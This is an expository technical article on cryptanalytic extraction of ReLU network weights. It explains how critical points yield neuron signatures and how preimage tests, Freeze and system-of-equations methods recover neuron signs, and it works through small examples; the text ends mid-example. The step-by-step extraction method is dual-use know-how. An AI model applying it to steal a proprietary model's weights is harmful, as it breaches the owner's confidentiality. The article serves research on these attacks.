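# Preimage existence and weight extraction in ReLU networks

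## ReLU networks, hidden states and the extraction problem

A ReLU network is a neural network that alternates affine maps, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant vector, with the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Firms often keep a trained network's weights secret and let customers see only its outputs. Model extraction means trying to work out the weights from those outputs. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated extraction as a problem in cryptanalysis, the breaking of ciphers, and recovered small networks one layer at a time.

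One step of their attack depends on whether some input produces a chosen set of values for all the neurons in a hidden layer. Such an input is called a preimage. The step takes little computation when preimages exist, but when they didn't, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in the layer, and the work doubles with each added neuron.

### Notation

A fully connected network with $k$ hidden layers is the function

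$$f = f_{k+1} \circ \sigma \circ f_k \circ \cdots \circ \sigma \circ f_1, \qquad f_j(x) = A_j x + b_j,$$

where $\sigma$ applies $\max(t, 0)$ to each coordinate. The input has $d_0$ coordinates and layer $j$ has $d_j$ neurons, its width. The weight matrix $A_j$ therefore has $d_j$ rows and $d_{j-1}$ columns. Row $i$ holds the weights coming into neuron $i$, and entry $i$ of the vector $b_j$ is that neuron's bias. No ReLU follows the last map. Researchers write the widths as a chain, so a 784-128-1 network takes 784 numbers (the pixels of a small image, say), has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and returns a single number. Convolutional layers fit the same notation, because a convolution is a matrix product with a particular pattern of weights.

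The hidden state at layer $j$ is the vector of values just before that layer's ReLU:

$$f_{1..j}(x) = (f_j \circ \sigma \circ f_{j-1} \circ \cdots \circ \sigma \circ f_1)(x) \in \mathbb{R}^{d_j}.$$

The layer output is the hidden state after the ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. For example, if the hidden state is $(3, -1)$, the layer output is $(3, 0)$, and the next layer receives only the layer output. A preimage of a vector $h \in \mathbb{R}^{d_j}$ is an input $x \in \mathbb{R}^{d_0}$ with $f_{1..j}(x) = h$. Because $x$ is an input to the whole network, computing $f_{1..j}(x)$ involves applying every ReLU before layer $j$.

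A neuron is active at an input if its entry in the hidden state is positive, inactive if the entry is negative, and critical if it is zero. An input at which a neuron is critical is a critical point of that neuron. (Carlini and colleagues call such an input a "witness"; the name used here is that of Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*.)

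As long as no neuron changes state, each ReLU acts as a fixed diagonal matrix $I_j$, with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. The whole network then collapses to a single affine map,

$$f(x) = A_{k+1} M_k M_{k-1} \cdots M_1 x + \beta, \qquad M_j = I_j A_j,$$

with a constant $\beta$. A set of inputs on which no neuron changes between active and inactive is a linear region. The critical points of a first-layer neuron form a flat hyperplane of dimension $d_0 - 1$. Those of a deeper neuron form a surface that is flat inside each region of the earlier layers and bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron.

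A network is contractive if no layer is wider than the one before it ($d_j \le d_{j-1}$) and expansive if some layer is wider than its input. These terms describe layer widths, not whether the map shrinks distances. Carlini and colleagues attacked both kinds, including a contractive 40-20-10-10-1 network and an expansive 10-20-20-1 network. They remark that most small networks are contractive but almost all the interesting ones in practice are expansive. The image classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked, with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs, is contractive only because equal widths count.

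### The attacker's position

In the 2020 attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture, meaning the number of layers and their widths, and knows that every activation is a ReLU. The attacker can submit any real vector as an input, including invalid images with negative pixels, and can choose each query based on earlier answers. The network returns its exact numerical output, computed in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. Carlini and colleagues also assume, without loss of generality, that the output is a single number.

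They regard only the ReLU assumption as fundamental, since the method needs a piecewise linear function. Later work has relaxed several of the other assumptions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered the depth, widths and weights in end-to-end experiments on contractive and expansive networks. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, used all of a network's outputs at once and also tested their method in 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. Some attacks use only the predicted class, as in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

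### What counts as success

No attacker can recover the exact weights from outputs, because many sets of weights compute the same function. Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, and the columns of the next weight matrix to match, leaves the output unchanged. So does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by some $c > 0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) therefore sets the hardest sensible goal as functional equivalence, in which the copy agrees with the original on every input.

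Arithmetic on a computer is inexact, so Carlini and colleagues use a version with tolerances. Two networks $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ of inputs if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

One attack extracted a copy of a 784-128-1 network with about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits. The extraction took under an hour and roughly three million queries ($2^{21.5}$), and the copy's worst-case error was about $2^{-25}$.

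Reordering and positive rescaling are often, but not always, the only ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. Grillo and Montúfar proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of weights that the function determines up to those two operations. They also constructed open sets of weights where other, hidden changes preserve the function, even though no smaller version of the architecture could compute it. Carlini and colleagues had suspected something similar in 2020, after finding pairs of networks that agreed to within $2^{-45}$ on almost all inputs but whose weights they could not match up. This extra freedom in the weights does not hinder an attacker who only wants the function.

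Jagielski and colleagues constructed worst-case two-layer networks of width $3k$ that are non-zero on such a small part of the input space that an attacker needs on the order of $p^k$ queries to find it, where $p$ is the number of values each input coordinate can take. They also showed that deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known. Any claim of efficient extraction therefore applies only to networks that were not designed to resist it.

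### Recovering a layer up to its signs

The attack starts by looking for kinks in the network's output. Along a random line through the input space, the output is a piecewise linear function of position, and its slope can change only where some neuron is critical. The attacker estimates the slope at both ends of an interval on the line from pairs of nearby queries. If the slopes differ, the interval contains a critical point, and the attacker keeps halving the interval until he locates it.

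Suppose the critical point $x^*$ belongs to a first-layer neuron with weights $a = (a_1, \dots, a_{d_0})$. A tiny step to one side makes the neuron active and a tiny step to the other makes it inactive, while every other neuron keeps its state. When we subtract the output's derivatives along coordinate $i$ on the two sides, the contributions of all the other neurons cancel. This leaves $\pm g a_i$, where $g$ is the neuron's combined effect on the output. Neither $g$ nor the sign is known, but both are the same for every coordinate, so dividing one difference by another gives the ratio $a_i / a_m$. With weights $(2, -6, 4)$ and $g = 1/2$, the differences are $(1, -3, 2)$ or $(-1, 3, -2)$. Either way, the ratios to the first entry are $(1, -3, 2)$.

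These ratios form the neuron's signature, which is its weights up to one unknown common factor. They also determine the bias up to the same factor, because $a \cdot x^* + b = 0$ at the critical point $x^*$.

A random line also crosses the critical surfaces of deeper neurons, and the attacker cannot tell in advance which layer a critical point comes from. Carlini and colleagues look for repeated signatures, because two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same signature, while points from deeper layers should give unrelated vectors. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) showed that this rule fails as depth grows. If two critical points of one deep neuron share the same pattern of active neurons in the layers between, their false signatures also match, and the attacker mistakes them for critical points of a neuron in the layer under attack.

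Once he has the first layer, signs included, the attacker can compute its output for any input. He then treats that output as the input of a network with one layer fewer and starts again. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. At layer $j > 1$ he can no longer change one coordinate of the layer's input at a time, so he steps in random directions $\Delta$ from the critical point and measures a second difference:

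$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\big(f(x^* + \epsilon\Delta) + f(x^* - \epsilon\Delta) - 2f(x^*)\big) = g\,\big|\,a \cdot \Gamma\Delta\,\big|.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the already known matrix that turns a small change in the input into a change in the output of layer $j-1$. Comparing the result for $\Delta + \Delta'$ with the results for $\Delta$ and $\Delta'$ shows whether the two quantities inside the bars have the same sign. With enough directions, the attacker can solve a system of linear equations for $a$, again up to a factor.

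Neurons that are inactive in layer $j-1$ output zero near $x^*$, so the attacker cannot recover the weights attached to them from that point. One critical point therefore yields only a partial signature, for instance $(a_1, a_2, 0, a_4, 0)$, and another point of the same neuron might yield a multiple of $(a_1, a_2, 0, 0, a_5)$. The ratio $a_1 / a_2$ is the same in both, so the attacker merges them into $(a_1, a_2, 0, a_4, a_5)$ and keeps looking for points that reveal the third weight.

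Liu and colleagues found a second weakness in the 2020 method. If some earlier layer has fewer active neurons than layer $j-1$, the equations have many solutions, and the method returns a wrong one. In the fourth layer of a network with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, only about 6% of the critical points gave a system with a unique solution. Liu and colleagues made at least 90% of the target layer's critical points usable by intersecting the solution sets of pairs of points.

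The attacker doesn't need to correct for the unknown order of the neurons or the size of each unknown factor. He recovers each layer relative to his own copy of the previous one, so the columns of the next matrix come out already reordered and rescaled to fit. The last map has no ReLU after it, and he solves for it directly from ordinary input-output pairs. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) still goes from critical points to signatures to signs, layer by layer.

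### Why the sign matters

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged, but a negative factor can change it. For example, a neuron with one input that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 4)$ and has outgoing weight 1 gives zero up to $x = 2$ and then rises with slope 2. Multiplying the weight and bias by 3 and the outgoing weight by 1/3 gives $\tfrac{1}{3}\mathrm{ReLU}(6x - 12)$, which equals the original function at every $x$. Using the factor $-1$ instead gives $-\mathrm{ReLU}(4 - 2x)$, which is 0 at $x = 3$, where the original is 2, and $-4$ at $x = 0$, where the original is 0.

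This is specific to the ReLU. For networks that use the hyperbolic tangent instead, flipping a neuron's sign is a symmetry, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes. Since $\tanh(-t) = -\tanh(t)$, negating the outgoing weight undoes the flip.

The derivative measurements cannot determine the neuron's sign. $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 4)$ has slope 0 to the left of $x = 2$ and slope 2 to the right; $\mathrm{ReLU}(4 - 2x)$ has slope $-2$ to the left and 0 to the right. In both cases the slope increases by 2. If this neuron were the whole network, the attacker could determine its sign by checking which side is flat. In a larger network, the other neurons add the same unknown slope to both sides, so the attacker can no longer tell which side was flat. In general $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-t) = t$, so the two candidates differ by an affine function, which has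 no kink to measure. This is also why the formula for the second difference contains an absolute value. Carlini and colleagues write in the slides for their talk that "local information is insufficient to recover neuron signs".

With one sign bit unknown per neuron, a layer of 256 neurons has $2^{256}$ possible sign patterns, and the attacker needs the right one before peeling off the layer.

### Sufficiently contractive networks

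Preimages offer a way round the search, since an attacker who can set the hidden state at will can push one neuron to either side of zero, hold the rest still and watch the output. Carlini and colleagues gave a name to the networks where this is possible. A network is sufficiently contractive at layer $j$ if

$$\exists\, \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \forall\, h \in \mathbb{R}^{d_j} \text{ with } \|h\| < \varepsilon \;\; \exists\, x \in \mathbb{R}^{d_0} : \; f_{1..j}(x) = h.$$

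In words, every hidden state of layer $j$ within some fixed distance of zero has a preimage. The distance may be tiny, but every hidden state within it must have a preimage, whatever the signs of its entries. The preimages may lie anywhere in the input space. Two nearly identical hidden states may have preimages that are far apart, in different linear regions, and a single hidden state may have many preimages.

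Despite its name, the condition is not defined by layer widths. Carlini and colleagues observe that their sign test works under this condition because the definition includes the property the test needs. This makes the condition a convenient hypothesis, but an attacker cannot tell whether it holds from layer widths alone, such as 40-20-10-10-1. From the second layer on, each affine map receives only non-negative vectors and must still reach every small hidden state. The remaining question is which networks satisfy the definition.

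## How a preimage reveals the sign of a neuron

Suppose an attacker has recovered layers $1$ to $j-1$, including their signs, and knows each row of layer $j$ up to an unknown factor. He guesses a sign for every row and uses the resulting copy of the layer to compute an estimate $\hat h$ of the true hidden state $h$ for any input. For each neuron $i$, $\hat h_i = \lambda_i h_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the unknown non-zero factor in his copy of row $i$. His guess for neuron $i$ is right when $\lambda_i$ is positive.

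### The test with two preimages

Carlini and colleagues start from a critical point $x^*$ of neuron $i$. There $h_i = 0$, so $\hat h_i = 0$ as well, whatever the sign of $\lambda_i$. The attacker leaves the other entries of $\hat h$ alone, moves entry $i$ up and down by a step $\delta > 0$, and looks for preimages of the two new states:

$$\hat f_{1..j}(x_+) = \hat h + \delta e_i, \qquad \hat f_{1..j}(x_-) = \hat h - \delta e_i.$$

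Here $\hat f_{1..j}$ is his copy of the first $j$ layers, and $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. He computes both preimages on his copy, without querying the real network. Then he queries it at $x^*$, $x_+$ and $x_-$.

If the guess is right, the true value of neuron $i$ at $x_-$ is negative, so the ReLU outputs zero, as it did at $x^*$. Every other neuron in the layer has the same value as at $x^*$, so the layer output is the same and $f(x_-) = f(x^*)$. At $x_+$ the neuron passes a positive number to the next layer, and the network's output normally changes. If the guess is wrong, $f(x_+) = f(x^*)$ and the output normally changes at $x_-$ instead, so the attacker negates the row and its bias.

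The preimages may lie far from $x^*$ and in other linear regions. This does not affect the test, because the network's output depends on the input only through the hidden state of layer $j$. The step also does not have to be small, because the ReLU maps any negative value to zero. Carlini and colleagues use $\delta = 1$ in their description for one hidden layer, while Shen and colleagues use a small constant.

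On a computer, the attacker can test equality only up to a tolerance. Errors in the layers already recovered matter more than rounding in this comparison, because they shift neurons that the attacker meant to keep fixed. In the 2020 attack, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer's weights grew to about $10^{-4}$ in the second. Carlini and colleagues therefore refine each layer before moving to the next, which reduces the relative error in the weights from $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or better.

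### Why small hidden states are enough

A critical point that the attacker finds by searching along a line might have the hidden state $(0, 7, -12)$. The definition of sufficiently contractive does not cover states that far from zero. But the attacker can start from $h = 0$ instead, where every neuron in the layer is critical, so a single preimage $x_0$ of zero serves as the starting point for all of them. The states he needs next, $\delta e_i$ and $-\delta e_i$, lie at distance $\delta$ from zero. If every hidden state within distance $\varepsilon$ of zero has a preimage, choosing $\delta < \varepsilon$ guarantees that these two do.

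A layer of $d_j$ neurons takes $2d_j + 1$ queries, one at $x_0$ and two for each neuron. For example, a layer of 256 neurons takes 513 queries.

The attacker computes preimages of supposed states, but the definition is about true ones. The two differ by the factors $\lambda_i$, which scale each coordinate and flip the sign of some. Zero stays at zero, and if $\|\hat h\| < \varepsilon \min_i |\lambda_i|$, then $\|h\| < \varepsilon$. So if the real layer satisfies the condition, the attacker's copy does too, usually with a different distance. For instance, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and factors $2$, $-0.5$ and $4$, every supposed state within 0.05 of zero has a preimage. The attacker doesn't need to know the factors, because he can pick a small $\delta$ and try a smaller one if he finds no preimage.

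Wrong guesses for the other neurons don't affect the test either. If the attacker holds $\hat h_m$ fixed, he also holds $h_m$ fixed, whatever the sign of $\lambda_m$. He can therefore avoid the exponential search by testing the neurons one at a time, in any order. But the signs in the earlier layers have to be right, because a preimage has to pass through their ReLUs.

### An example with two neurons

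Take a network with two inputs, one hidden layer and the true hidden state

$$h = (x_1 - x_2,\; x_1 + x_2),$$

and let the output be $\sigma(h_1) + 2\sigma(h_2)$. The attacker holds the first row as $(-1, 1)$, which has the wrong sign, and the second as $(1, 1)$, which is correct. His supposed hidden state is therefore $(-x_1 + x_2,\; x_1 + x_2)$. Starting from zero with $\delta = 1$, he gets these results:

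| Supposed state | Preimage | True hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(0, 0)$ | 0 |
| $(1, 0)$ | $(-0.5, 0.5)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | 0 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | $(0.5, -0.5)$ | $(1, 0)$ | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | $(0, 1)$ | 2 |
| $(0, -1)$ | $(-0.5, -0.5)$ | $(0, -1)$ | 0 |

The attacker sees every column except the third. When he raises the first entry to 1, the output stays at 0, and when he lowers it to $-1$, the output rises to 1. The first neuron is active on the side where his copy is inactive, so he changes the row to $(1, -1)$. For the second neuron, the output changes on the positive side, so he keeps that row. The mistake in the first row does not affect this result.

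A wrong scale changes the numbers but not the conclusion. Suppose he had $(-3, -3)$ as the second row. The supposed state $(0, 1)$ would then have the preimage $(-1/6, -1/6)$ and output 0, and $(0, -1)$ would have the preimage $(1/6, 1/6)$ and output $2/3$. The output again equals its value at zero on exactly one side, and this time he concludes that the row must be negated.

The test works only if the activation function blocks negative values completely. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, show that it fails for the parametric ReLU (PReLU), which multiplies negative values by a learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. With a slope of 0.1 in the example, the outputs for the first neuron would be $-0.1$ and $1$, and neither equals the output at zero. The larger change would still identify the active side in this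 small network, but comparing sizes is a different test, and it can fail when later layers respond differently to the two steps. Chen and colleagues instead use methods that recover a neuron's sign and slope together.

### When the test is inconclusive

If the recovered weights are accurate, one of the two outputs must equal $f(x^*)$. The other output is less certain to differ. Carlini and colleagues point out that the layer's output changes on that side. In a network with one hidden layer, this must also change the final output, unless the neuron's outgoing weight is zero. In a deeper network, later layers may block the change, in which case both outputs equal $f(x^*)$ and the attacker learns nothing about the sign.

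The example shows this if the old output passes through one more neuron, so that the network returns $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sigma(h_1) + 2\sigma(h_2) - 3)$. All five inputs in the table now give 0. A longer step or a different starting state avoids the problem. With $\delta = 4$, testing the first neuron gives an output of 0 on one side and 1 on the other. At $h = (0, 2)$ the output is 1, and moving the first entry by 1 raises it to 2 on the active side.

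Starting from zero can make the test fail for the whole next layer. When the layer output is the zero vector, the values in the next layer equal its biases. If all of those biases are negative, every neuron in the next layer is inactive and stays inactive for small steps. This should be rare in wide networks. If each of 20 biases were negative independently with probability one half, all 20 would be negative about once in a million cases. When it does happen, the definition of sufficiently contractive does not help, because it provides preimages only for small hidden states.

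A critical point that the attacker found from a kink in the output doesn't have this problem. The kink exists only because the neuron affects the output there, so a small enough step to the active side must change the output. But $\hat h \pm \delta e_i$ may lie far from zero, where the definition doesn't guarantee preimages. An attacker can try both zero and an observed critical point, since they fail in different ways.

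If neither output equals $f(x^*)$, the attacker's copy contains an error. Shen and colleagues use this to find the width of a layer when the architecture is unknown. They guess a width, recover that many neurons and run the sign test. If the guess is too small, neither equality holds, because the attacker cannot keep the unrecovered neurons fixed. When the guess reaches the true width, one equality holds.

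### Freeze

The test so far allows preimages anywhere in the input space. Canales-Martínez and colleagues describe a local version, which they attribute to the 2020 attack and call Freeze. The attacker chooses an input $x$ and makes only small changes to it, so that no neuron switches between active and inactive. Within that linear region, a change $\Delta$ in the input changes the supposed hidden state by $\hat A_j \Gamma \Delta$, where $\Gamma$, as before, carries input changes to the output of layer $j-1$. For neuron $k$ the attacker solves

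$$\hat A_j \Gamma \Delta_k = \eta e_k$$

with a small $\eta$. The solution $\Delta_k$ moves neuron $k$ and freezes all the others in its layer.

He then compares $f(x + \Delta_k)$ with $f(x)$. If the output changes, neuron $k$ is active at $x$, so its true value there is positive. If the output stays the same, he takes the neuron to be inactive and its true value to be negative. If his copy gives the neuron a value of the opposite sign at $x$, he negates the row. The neuron should not be critical at $x$.

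In the two-neuron example, the output at $x = (1, 3)$ is 8, and the attacker's copy gives the hidden state $(2, 4)$. The change $(-0.05, 0.05)$ raises the first supposed value by 0.1 and leaves the second unchanged. The output stays at 8, so the first neuron is inactive. The copy gives it the positive value 2, so its sign in the copy is wrong. The change $(0.05, 0.05)$ changes only the second value and raises the output to 8.2. The second neuron is therefore active, and its supposed value is positive, so its sign is right.

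### Solving for all the signs at once

Canales-Martínez and colleagues also introduced a method that does not need to isolate any neuron. They call it SOE, for "system of equations". The attacker makes small changes $\Delta_1, \Delta_2, \dots$ to an input $x$ and measures how the output responds. For a target layer $i$, the response to $\Delta_k$ is

$$f(x + \Delta_k) - f(x) = G\, I_i\, A_i\, \Gamma\, \Delta_k,$$

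where $\Gamma$ now leads to the output of layer $i-1$, $I_i$ is the 0-1 matrix that records which neurons of layer $i$ are active, and $G$ is the row of numbers that gives the effect of the layer's output on the network's output near $x$. The attacker doesn't know $G$ or $I_i$. He collects them in a single unknown row $c = G I_i$, with one entry per neuron, and writes $y_k = A_i \Gamma \Delta_k$ for the change in the hidden state and $z_k$ for the measured change in the output. Each measurement then gives one linear equation:

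$$c \cdot y_k = z_k.$$

If neuron $m$ is inactive at $x$, the matrix $I_i$ multiplies its effect by zero, so $c_m = 0$. An active neuron normally has a non-zero entry in $c$. The attacker solves for $c$ to find which neurons are active, then compares this pattern with the signs of the values in his copy, as in Freeze.

Strictly speaking, he can compute $y_k$ only with his own rows, so its entries carry the unknown factors $\lambda_m$. Solving with these entries gives $c_m / \lambda_m$ instead of $c_m$. The factor changes the size of a non-zero entry and perhaps its sign, but a zero entry stays zero.

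At $x = (1, 3)$ in the example, the attacker can change one input coordinate at a time. The change $(0.1, 0)$ moves the supposed hidden state by $(-0.1, 0.1)$, and $(0, 0.1)$ moves it by $(0.1, 0.1)$. Both raise the output by 0.2. The equations are

$$-0.1c_1 + 0.1c_2 = 0.2, \qquad 0.1c_1 + 0.1c_2 = 0.2,$$

with the solution $c = (0, 2)$. The first neuron is inactive and the second is active, as Freeze also found.

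For a layer with $d_i$ neurons, SOE needs $d_i$ independent equations, which take $d_i + 1$ queries, one at $x$ and one for each change. Standard methods solve the system in time proportional to $d_i^3$. A layer of 256 neurons takes 257 queries and on the order of $2^{24}$ arithmetic operations.

Canales-Martínez and colleagues count Freeze as slower because it solves a separate system for each neuron. For the 784-128-1 network, they estimate that it takes $128 \times 784^3$ operations, which is between $2^{35}$ and $2^{36}$. For the same layer, $d_i^3$ is only $2^{21}$. The gap would shrink if the attacker factorised the matrix $\hat A_j \Gamma$ only once, since all the Freeze systems at one input share it. Freeze also takes only $d_i + 1$ queries if the attacker uses the same input for every neuron.

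Freeze and SOE can both mistake a blocked neuron for an inactive one. If later layers block an active neuron's effect at $x$, its entry in $c$ is zero and changing its value leaves the output unchanged. The preimage test would reveal this because the output would be the same on both sides, but Freeze and SOE test only one side. The attacker can check a doubtful neuron at a second input where his copy gives it a value of the opposite sign. If the inactive reading was correct, the neuron should now read as active.

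Limited precision causes errors too. The changes must be large enough to measure, but larger changes are more likely to switch some neuron and make the equations wrong. Canales-Martínez and colleagues use extra queries to check for such switches. Entries of $c$ that should be zero also come out slightly off, so the researchers set a small threshold below which an entry counts as zero. This worked for all the networks they studied, though they warn that zero and nonzero entries become harder to tell apart in deeper networks.

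### How many directions the attacker needs

The SOE equations determine $c$ only if the vectors $y_k$ point in $d_i$ independent directions. Each $y_k$ is $A_i$ times a change that the attacker can make in the input to layer $i$, so he needs at least $d_i$ independent changes. The number available at $x$ is the rank of $\Gamma$, also called the number of degrees of freedom. Inactive neurons in earlier layers reduce this rank. For example, if only 12 neurons of the previous layer are active at $x$, he cannot recover a whole layer of 20 neurons from that input.

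Freeze has the same requirement. To move each neuron of the layer separately, the attacker must be able to reach every direction in the space of hidden states, which is possible exactly when the $y_k$ can span that space. The requirements also match for a single neuron. If there are too few equations, two solutions for $c$ differ by a vector perpendicular to every $y_k$. The entry $c_m$ is the same in all solutions only if every such vector is zero in position $m$, which happens exactly when $e_m$ is a linear combination of the $y_k$. In that case, Freeze can also isolate neuron $m$. With generic weights, an attacker missing even one direction cannot isolate any neuron. Neuron Wiggle, a statistical method from the same 2023 work, avoids this cut-off by moving the target neuron more than the others instead of holding the others still.

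Later work reduces the number of directions that SOE needs. Liu and colleagues first use Neuron Wiggle to find neurons that are very probably inactive, then drop those neurons' unknowns from the equations, as described in *Normal Alignment* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). If a layer has 64 neurons and the attacker already knows that 30 are inactive, only 34 independent equations are needed to solve for the remaining 34 unknowns. If the attacker drops an active neuron by mistake, the remaining equations are wrong.

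Tang and colleagues extend Canales-Martínez and Santos's version of SOE for attackers that see only the predicted class. They combine equations from several inputs. This works when the same neurons in the target layer and all later layers are active for each input, because $c$ is then the same. Which neurons are active in the earlier layers may differ between inputs, and these differences contribute new directions.

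### What the definition demands and what sign recovery needs

The definition of sufficiently contractive requires a preimage for every small hidden state, but the preimage test uses only $2d_j + 1$ of these preimages. Freeze and SOE need one input, chosen by the attacker, from which he can move the hidden state in every direction. This input doesn't have to be a preimage of zero.

The definition implies that such an input exists. The network has finitely many linear regions, and in each of them the hidden state is an affine function of the input. If every region had some direction in which the attacker could not move the hidden state, the reachable hidden states would lie on finitely many flat pieces of lower dimension. These pieces could not cover all the hidden states near zero, just as finitely many lines cannot fill a disc. So in at least one region, the attacker can move the hidden state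 in every direction.

The reverse is false. Let the first layer of a network return its two inputs, so that its output is $z = (\sigma(x_1), \sigma(x_2))$, and let the second hidden state be

$$h = (z_1 + z_2 - 1,\; z_1 + 2z_2 - 3).$$

The first layer would have to output $z = (-1, 2)$ to reach $h = 0$, but $z_1$ cannot be negative. Every hidden state close enough to zero also requires a negative $z_1$, so the network is not sufficiently contractive at layer 2. Each second-layer neuron still has critical points, such as $(0.5, 0.5)$ for the first and $(1, 1)$ for the second, and the attacker can get the neurons' signatures from points like these. At $x = (2, 2)$, the attacker can also change either neuron's value without changing the other's. Adding $(0.2, -0.1)$ to $x$ raises only the first neuron's value, and adding $(-0.1, 0.1)$ raises only the second's.

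Canales-Martínez and colleagues write that the 2020 paper limits Freeze to "sufficiently contracting" networks, which they explain as networks whose widths fall by roughly half at each layer. The 2020 definition does not include this ratio, which is a rule of thumb for keeping enough directions when about half the neurons in each layer are inactive.

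## Conditions for one and two layers

No ReLU comes between the attacker's input and the first layer, so linear algebra is enough to determine which of that layer's hidden states have preimages. The second layer receives only non-negative inputs, so small hidden states can lack preimages even when both weight matrices are as good as possible.

### One layer

A preimage of a first-layer hidden state $h$ is a solution of $A_1 x = h - b_1$. Over all inputs $x$, the vectors $A_1 x$ form a subspace whose dimension is the rank of $A_1$. This subspace is all of $\mathbb{R}^{d_1}$ only if the rank is $d_1$, which requires $d_1 \le d_0$ because $A_1$ has $d_0$ columns.

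When the rank is $d_1$, the matrix $A_1 A_1^\top$ is invertible. If $A_1 A_1^\top y = 0$, then $\|A_1^\top y\|^2 = y \cdot A_1 A_1^\top y = 0$, so $A_1^\top y = 0$, and because the rows of $A_1$ are independent, $y = 0$. The attacker can therefore write a preimage down:

$$x = A_1^+ (h - b_1), \qquad A_1^+ = A_1^\top (A_1 A_1^\top)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying by $A_1$ and adding $b_1$ gives back $h$. The matrix $A_1^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $A_1$, and the formula gives the shortest preimage. Every other preimage differs from it by a vector $v$ with $A_1 v = 0$. Suppose an attacker wants the value 10 from a single neuron with weights $(1, 2, 2)$ and bias 1. Since $A_1 A_1^\top = 9$, the formula gives $x = (1, 2, 2)$. The vector $(2, -1, 0)$ has a dot product of 0 with the weights, so adding it to $x$ gives another preimage, $(3, 1, 2)$.

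If the first layer of the 784-128-1 network has full rank, there are 656 degrees of freedom in choosing each preimage. The first layer of the 10-20-20-1 network cannot guarantee a preimage, because its hidden states lie on a flat piece of at most 10 dimensions in a 20-dimensional space.

If the rank is below $d_1$, some nonzero $y$ satisfies $A_1^\top y = 0$, and then $y \cdot h = y \cdot b_1$ for every input. For instance, if a third neuron's weights are the sum of the first two neurons', then $h_3 - h_1 - h_2$ is constant, so the attacker cannot change $h_3$ while keeping $h_1$ and $h_2$ fixed. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (2022) gives the general lemma that either a vector is a combination of a matrix's columns, or some $y$ is perpendicular to all the columns but not to the vector.

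The definition of sufficiently contractive requires only small hidden states to have preimages. At the first layer, this is equivalent to requiring all hidden states to have them, because a flat set that contains a ball around zero is the whole space. So, whatever the bias, the network is sufficiently contractive at layer 1 if and only if $A_1$ has rank $d_1$, in which case the first layer is onto.

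This works only if the attacker can submit any real vector, since the formula may well return negative entries. *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (2019) requires non-negative inputs when it describes preimages. Under that requirement, the first layer has the same restriction as the second layer, which is discussed below.

### What the second layer can receive

Suppose from now on that the first layer is onto. The attacker can then produce any non-negative vector $z$ as its output. He treats $z$ as a hidden state and computes an input for it with the pseudoinverse, and the ReLU passes $z$ on unchanged. No input produces an output with a negative entry. The second hidden state therefore ranges over the set

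$$R = \{\, b_2 + A_2 z : z \ge 0 \,\},$$

where $z \ge 0$ means that every entry of $z$ is at least zero.

$R$ consists of $b_2$ plus all non-negative combinations of the columns of $A_2$. Column $i$ holds the weights from first-layer neuron $i$ to the second layer. Increasing that neuron's activation moves the second hidden state along the column, and the attacker cannot reduce the activation below zero. The non-negative combinations of the columns form a cone, a set that contains every non-negative multiple of each of its points. $R$ is this cone with its tip moved to $b_2$.

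Negative values at the first layer do not enlarge $R$, but they can give one hidden state many preimages because ReLU maps every number at or below zero to zero (*An Analytical Approach to Compute the Exact Preimage of Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, 2022).

The following example does not come from a published attack, and its numbers are small enough to check by hand. Let the network have two inputs, and let

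$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_1 = 0, \quad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1.5 \\ -1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$ span a wedge between the directions of slope $1/2$ and slope 2, with its tip at $(-1.5, -1.5)$. To reach the state $(0.1, -0.1)$, the attacker solves $A_2 z = (1.6, 1.4)$ and gets $z = (1.2, 0.8)$. Both entries are positive, so $x = (1.2, 0.8)$ is a preimage. For the state $(-0.5, -1)$, the solution is $z = (1, 0)$, and every input $(1, t)$ with $t \le 0$ is a preimage.

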